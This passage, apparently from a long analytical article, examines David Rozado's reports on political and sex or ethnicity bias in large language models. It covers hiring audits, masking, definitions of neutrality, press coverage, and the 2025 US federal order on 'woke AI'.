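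The models also had to choose one of two people. When Rozado had models in the hiring study rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women's ratings were higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference. A model that would rate two CVs 8.00 and 8.01 if it could use decimals would give both an 8 when rating them separately, but would have to choose one when comparing them.

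Rozado argues that comparing candidates reveals biases that don't show up when they are rated separately. That is plausible, but it also means that his percentages apply to close comparisons between two candidates, and a company that scores applicants one by one should expect smaller gaps. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a paper on order effects, notes that most earlier research on hiring scored CVs one at a time, but that more researchers now recommend comparisons because they consider that method more consistent. Comparison may therefore be more consistent but also more sensitive to irrelevant details.

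### Other hiring audits

Gaebler and colleagues avoided both limitations. They used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 801 people who had sent a CV and recorded a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models from 2024 or earlier then rated the applications one at a time. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

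This supports Rozado's finding on sex, using real documents and no forced choice. The racial gaps ran in the same direction as his but were more noticeable. Gaebler and his colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 and found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

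Other audits have found racial bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Wilson and Caliskan (2024), who found that names associated with white people were favoured in 85% of comparisons and that black men did worst. They tested systems that turn CVs into lists of numbers and retrieve the closest matches, not chatbots that read two CVs and explain a choice. A company's hiring software can include both kinds of system, so an applicant could be disadvantaged at one stage and favoured at the next.

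*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts the preference for women found in several studies with work by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that adverts for jobs in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and that ChatGPT repeated this framing when it assessed candidates. The direction of the bias may depend on the task and the advert. There is a hint of this in Rozado's hiring study, where the models chose women more often in all 70 professions, but the preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48).

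Auditors can also miss a bias by testing sex and ethnicity separately, as Rozado did in 2026. If a model favoured black women and marked down black men, the two effects could cancel out in an average for all black candidates. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article about a study of five leading models, stresses the need to look at sex and ethnicity in combination.

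Models may also be sensitive to small changes in general. Another 2025 audit, *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that retrieval models sometimes reacted as strongly to non-demographic changes as to changes of race or sex. The effect of position in Rozado's experiments fits that explanation, but unreliability alone would not explain why his models chose women more often than men, since random errors should favour both equally.

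### Masking and the two kinds of fairness

Masking means removing names, sex, ethnicity and similar cues from a case before giving it to a model. In the 2026 report, removing the sex label but keeping the names cut the women's lead over an even split from 6.4 percentage points to 4.1. In the hiring study, Rozado replaced men's names with "Candidate A" and women's with "Candidate B". The models then chose Candidate A in 52.3% of decisions, apparently because of a slight bias toward the letter A. When he assigned each letter equally often to men and women, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

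This result was almost inevitable, because he had told the models that wrote the CVs to leave out any sign of the person's sex, so only the names identified it. Real applications are harder to mask. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could accurately infer race and sex even after the researchers had removed names and pronouns. Masking also made little difference to the gaps between groups in the original applications. Those gaps don't prove discrimination, since the real applicants may have differed in their qualifications.

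Even perfect masking would serve only individual fairness, not group fairness. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for 50 jobs, and that 60 from the first group and 40 from the second are qualified, all equally. A masked system that chose at random among the qualified would hire about 30 from the first group and 20 from the second. The second group's hiring rate would be two-thirds of the first's, below the four-fifths threshold for concern in a US government rule of thumb. Hiring 25 from each group would satisfy people who define group fairness as equal results, but qualified applicants would then have a 42% chance of a job in the first group and a 63% chance in the second.

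Rozado's paired experiments do not require that choice, because swapping the labels gives men and women the same set of documents. A model would choose women half the time whether it treated individuals alike or aimed for equal results, so choosing women in 56.4% of decisions meets neither standard.

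## Policy recommendations and reception

### What the reports recommend

In the 2023 brief, Rozado mostly addressed developers. He asked them to keep AI systems neutral on most normative questions and have them offer facts, reliable sources and a range of legitimate views instead of taking sides. He objected in particular to chatbots that claim to be neutral while favouring one side. He also wanted companies to be open about how their systems work, and suggested that outside institutions publish report cards on the bias of popular systems. He was more tentative about unequal treatment of groups. He called it a "slippery slope" and, in most cases, contrary to the values of liberal democracies, but left society to consider whether it is ever justified.

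By 2025 Rozado was also proposing that companies tell users about the training data, design choices and human feedback behind a model, and publish measurements of its biases. He wanted more money for interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its output. Developers whose systems advise people on health, money or law would have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the user's interest. Regulators could act against misleading claims of impartiality in advertising, and governments could set standards for transparency and bias in the systems they buy. He also called for independent organisations to monitor models continuously, because he did not want to rely on developers alone.

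This list is fairly interventionist for a free-market institute. Purchasing standards apply only to sales to the buyer that sets them, but fiduciary duties would bind every developer in the fields concerned. Independent monitoring is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, since Rozado's own tests show that an outsider needs only access to a model. The monitor would still have to choose a measure. Gemini came last in Rozado's ranking but first for balance in the *Washington Post*'s test, and a reader comparing two such results would want to know whether the model or the method had changed.

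In the 2026 report, Rozado recommends that organisations using AI to choose between people mask sex, ethnicity and, where feasible, names, and regularly audit the results for each group. To do both, they have to keep the demographic information where the model cannot see it. He also recommends independent reviews, a way for people to appeal, and openness about whether a system favours individual or group fairness, within what the law allows.

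Rozado suggests reducing the effect of the preference for the first-listed person by running each comparison several times in random order and averaging the results. For a choice between two people, four random orders have a one in eight chance of listing the same person first every time. Running the comparison twice in each order is simpler, takes the same number of runs, and lists each person first equally often.

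### The argument for neutrality

Rozado's case for neutrality begins with his 2023 prediction that chatbots would replace search engines and that people would depend on them for everyday decisions, which would give the systems great influence over what people believe. There is now some evidence of that influence. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which conversations with an LLM changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any intention to persuade. In 2025 Rozado added that AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, could turn a bias in text into biased actions.

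He then argues that political lean in chatbots is harmful whether or not they all share it. If they all lean the same way, society may lose the variety of views it needs to solve difficult problems, or split into people who trust AI and people who see it as manipulation. If they lean in different directions, people may choose the chatbot that agrees with them and become more polarised. Neutrality avoids both outcomes. None of the three reports tests these forecasts. The second forecast also depends on people choosing a chatbot for its politics, when many may care more about its price or how well it writes code.

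Rozado's argument relies on a distinction between factual and normative questions. He thinks a chatbot should not take a stance on normative questions, such as whether a country should have a monarchy. His argument also requires neutrality to be achievable, and he cites studies in which cheap fine-tuning moved models to the left, the centre or the right.

The premise about facts and values is the easiest to dispute, because many political questions involve both and people disagree about which kind of question they are looking at. President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of an ideology he called destructive. Yet social scientists can test whether employers treat matching applications differently by race. If a developer treats the existence of systemic racism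 as a factual question and the model answers with a plain "yes," people who consider it a doctrine will find the answer partisan. Presenting both sides instead will seem evasive to people who consider it a documented fact.

In 2023 Rozado asked for neutrality between "legitimate" opinions, which leaves someone to decide what is legitimate. In 2025 he referred instead to lawful normative issues that divide people along partisan lines. This standard is easier to apply, but almost every opinion is lawful in the United States, so it depends mostly on whether an issue divides the parties. A chatbot could therefore answer a moral question directly while the parties agreed on it, but would have to stop once they disagreed.

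*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a broader objection, arguing that political neutrality is not well defined and that political bias therefore cannot be either. This goes too far as a criticism of Rozado's measurements, because a reader can tell that one essay is more one-sided than another without knowing exactly where the centre is. It is a stronger criticism of his advice, because a developer trying to make a model neutral needs a way to tell when it is neutral.

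### Balanced approval and truth-seeking

Stray and colleagues offer a definition that a developer could apply. They ask people on each side of an issue how much they approve of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores,

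|s₁ − s₂|.

For example, a one-sided answer might score 0.80 with supporters of a policy and 0.35 with opponents, a balanced answer 0.70 and 0.66, and a refusal 0.40 with both. The refusal has no gap, but it is excluded because both sides prefer the balanced answer. Of the other two, the balanced answer has the smaller gap, 0.04 against 0.45, so it counts as neutral.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 divisive American issues and took 200 questions about them from Reddit, some neutral and some heated. They collected the ordinary answers of five models and had GPT 5.4 write three more, one for each side and one with a short paragraph for each side. More than 7,400 Americans gave their own positions and rated the answers. Every issue had an answer that both sides rated highly, and the two-paragraph version was most often the neutral one. The two sides' approval of it differed by less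 than 5% on average, and people rated it less than 10% below an answer that agreed with them. The ordinary answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives.

These results support Rozado's advice to present several viewpoints, and they suggest that a company would not lose many partisan users by following it. But both sides may approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than questions about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Someone therefore still has to separate facts from values before the survey begins.

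Rozado has since tried to measure truth-seeking separately. In the Manifund proposal, he describes comparing how favourably a model treats each side as the "least conclusive" approach to political bias, though much of his 2025 report relies on such comparisons. He prefers what he calls turnabout tests, in which a model judges the same material twice with only the political cue changed. For instance, the quality of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on its author's politics, so a model that changes its verdict when the author is described as conservative has applied two standards.

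In an update on the same page, Rozado reports results from 30 models. On average, they modestly favoured proofs, computer code, paintings and CVs linked to a left-leaning person over those linked to a right-leaning person, though more capable models did so less. The bias was larger when the material itself was politically framed, as with news articles or data on whether a policy had worked, and in those cases it did not shrink in more capable models. Instructions to ignore political cues reduced the bias but did not remove it. Rozado plans to give people the same tasks to see whether they are more consistent.

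Turnabout tests avoid the problem that politicians' records can affect the tone of what a model writes about them. They work best on material like the proofs, but with political material the two versions may not be equally believable. A report that a party has backed a policy it normally opposes is more surprising than a report that it has backed one it normally supports, and a careful reader might reasonably want more evidence for it.

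### The press releases

The Manhattan Institute issued a press release with each report, and the first two releases have a political angle that the reports lack. The release *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023) warns that the Biden administration's efforts on equity could embed more bias in AI systems at federal agencies such as the Department of Defense. Rozado does not discuss the administration in the body of that report, and he tested no government systems. The release also attributes the unequal flagging of insults to ChatGPT, although he found it in OpenAI's separate moderation filter, and it omits his idea of report cards.

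Two years later the Institute linked Rozado's work to a Republican president's plans. The Manhattan Institute's *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025) opens with a $500 billion AI infrastructure programme and praises Trump's "bold vision". The report's main text does not mention the programme, and the release names OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as its backers. The release summarises Rozado's four methods accurately, but it lists the least biased models without adding that they still lean left, and it omits his caution that other methods might rank them differently.

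The third release, the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026), mentions no administration and calls the effects "modest". Its only exaggeration is the claim that removing demographic cues greatly reduced or eliminated the disparities. That is right for the very small difference by ethnicity, but for sex, Rozado wrote that removing the label reduced the preference for women "only slightly".

### News coverage and citations

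Conservative media reported the result on the moderation filter in February 2023, before the Institute published it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’ That Targets Whites, Republicans* credits "research scientist David Rozado" and does not mention the Institute. It also wrongly implies that he typed the insults into ChatGPT.

Khanal (2023) attributed the finding to the Manhattan Institute in *ChatGPT allows hate speech against GOP*, published on the technology site TechStory on 14 March, the day the brief came out. The headline blames ChatGPT, and the article describes OpenAI's technology as designed to be more forgiving of "hateful right-wing speech". Rozado had instead found that the filter was more lenient towards insults aimed at conservatives. The Institute's press release may have encouraged reporters to confuse the filter with ChatGPT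 in March, but it cannot explain the same confusion in February.

RightWingGPT brought Rozado coverage in the *New York Times* and *Wired*. According to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, which relays the *Times* article, Rozado never released the model but let the newspaper try it. When reporters asked about right-wing conspiracy theories, it repeated misinformation. So the extra training had affected not only the model's opinions but also what it presented as fact, and the political quizzes in the 2023 brief could not show this second effect.

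The *Times* returned to his research in March 2024 with an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *How Chatbots became Political*. It draws on a preprint by Rozado, whom it introduces as a machine-learning researcher, rather than on an Institute report. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, asked whether developers were steering their models to the left, but then quoted his warning that the results were not evidence of a deliberate effort. The Institute's own magazine was less careful. A week after the 2025 report, City Journal's editors (2025) introduced his findings in a newsletter by recalling that Google's Gemini had refused to make pictures of white people, although Rozado's report concerns text and he tested no image generators for it.

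Academic authors can often cite a preprint or journal article by Rozado instead of an Institute report. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites his 2023 and 2024 journal articles on the politics of chatbots. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, an earlier statement of the balanced-approval idea from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, reproduces a chart from his 2024 work.

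Rozado might have won attention on the right without the Institute. Conservative journalists had found the work behind the February article on his Substack without the Institute's help. By March, interest in ChatGPT was also growing quickly, and RightWingGPT would have made a good story whoever published it. Academics may have cited versions without the Institute's name because they usually cite a journal article when there is one, whatever they think of think tanks. The Institute clearly changed the name attached to the filter result in some coverage. A researcher would have to show readers the same report under different publishers' names to find out whether it also changed how far people believed the result.

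### The federal order on "woke AI"

Trump signed his order on 23 July 2025, six months after Rozado suggested that governments use their purchasing power against bias. It directs federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the openness requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model or its test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, it can charge the vendor for removing the system.

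The two principles resemble Rozado's division between factual and normative questions, but neither he nor the Manhattan Institute appears in the order. The evidence in the Federal Register text is three anecdotes about unnamed AI models, including one that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Measurements like Rozado's would have been better evidence that the problem is common.

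Writing in City Journal that week, the conservative activist Christopher Rufo said that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had asked him how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. His answer started from the claim that AI companies "deliberately select the values" in their products. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" of values for its models, and Rufo wrote that many people consider its AI the most left-wing.

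Rozado's 2025 findings do not fit that description well. He ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth least biased of 20 models, and he wrote that a political lean acquired in later training is not necessarily deliberate. Rufo is right that companies choose values, as Anthropic's published values show. But choosing to respect human rights is different from choosing to favour Democrats, and a list of values cannot show how a model answers questions about tax or immigration.

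The disagreement matters in practice because the order forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding political judgements. If Rozado's explanation is correct, a model could come last in his ranking without breaking that rule. Rufo does not mention Rozado in his account, so he does not directly link the reports to the order.

The guidance that followed does not either. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, tells agencies how to apply the order. It restates the original neutrality principle but shortens "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) to "ideological dogmas". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, help for users and a way to report bad output. Asking for the results of the vendor's own bias tests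 is optional. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), agencies should generally expect more information from vendors closer to the model's developer.

Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) wrote in a policy letter that agencies must enforce the two principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It sets no minimum score for models and provides for no independent monitor, so it falls well short of what Rozado had recommended. In the Manifund proposal, he complained that the order required neutrality and truth-seeking without specifying how to measure them or what to do when they conflict, and the guidance does not specify these either.

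Companies have begun to publish their own measurements of political bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, under strong political pressure, released an automated test of "political even-handedness" in November 2025, and that its own model matched or beat competitors on it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built on realistic conversations, which is close to the open-ended text Rozado prefers, though the description does not connect the test to him. Such tests partly provide the disclosure he asked for, but they do not replace outside monitoring, and Stray and colleagues criticise them because important details of their methods are private.

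Opposition to the order also came from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, which called neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into enforceable policy. Its analysts objected that the key terms have no formal definition, so each administration could decide which speech counts as biased. They accepted that the order is unlikely to violate the First Amendment, since it covers only what the government buys, but thought it set a dangerous precedent and would impose costs on developers. Their point about definitions is sound, since the order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "ideological", and the wording of the neutrality principle changed within five months under the same president.

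R Street was more worried about state laws such as Colorado's, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating and applies to private companies as well as government suppliers. R Street's analysts see such laws as a way to write DEI into regulation. Rozado does not endorse any of these laws in the 2026 report, but he recommends auditing decisions for signs that some groups do worse than others. That advice is closer to the state laws than to the federal order, which requires no such audits.
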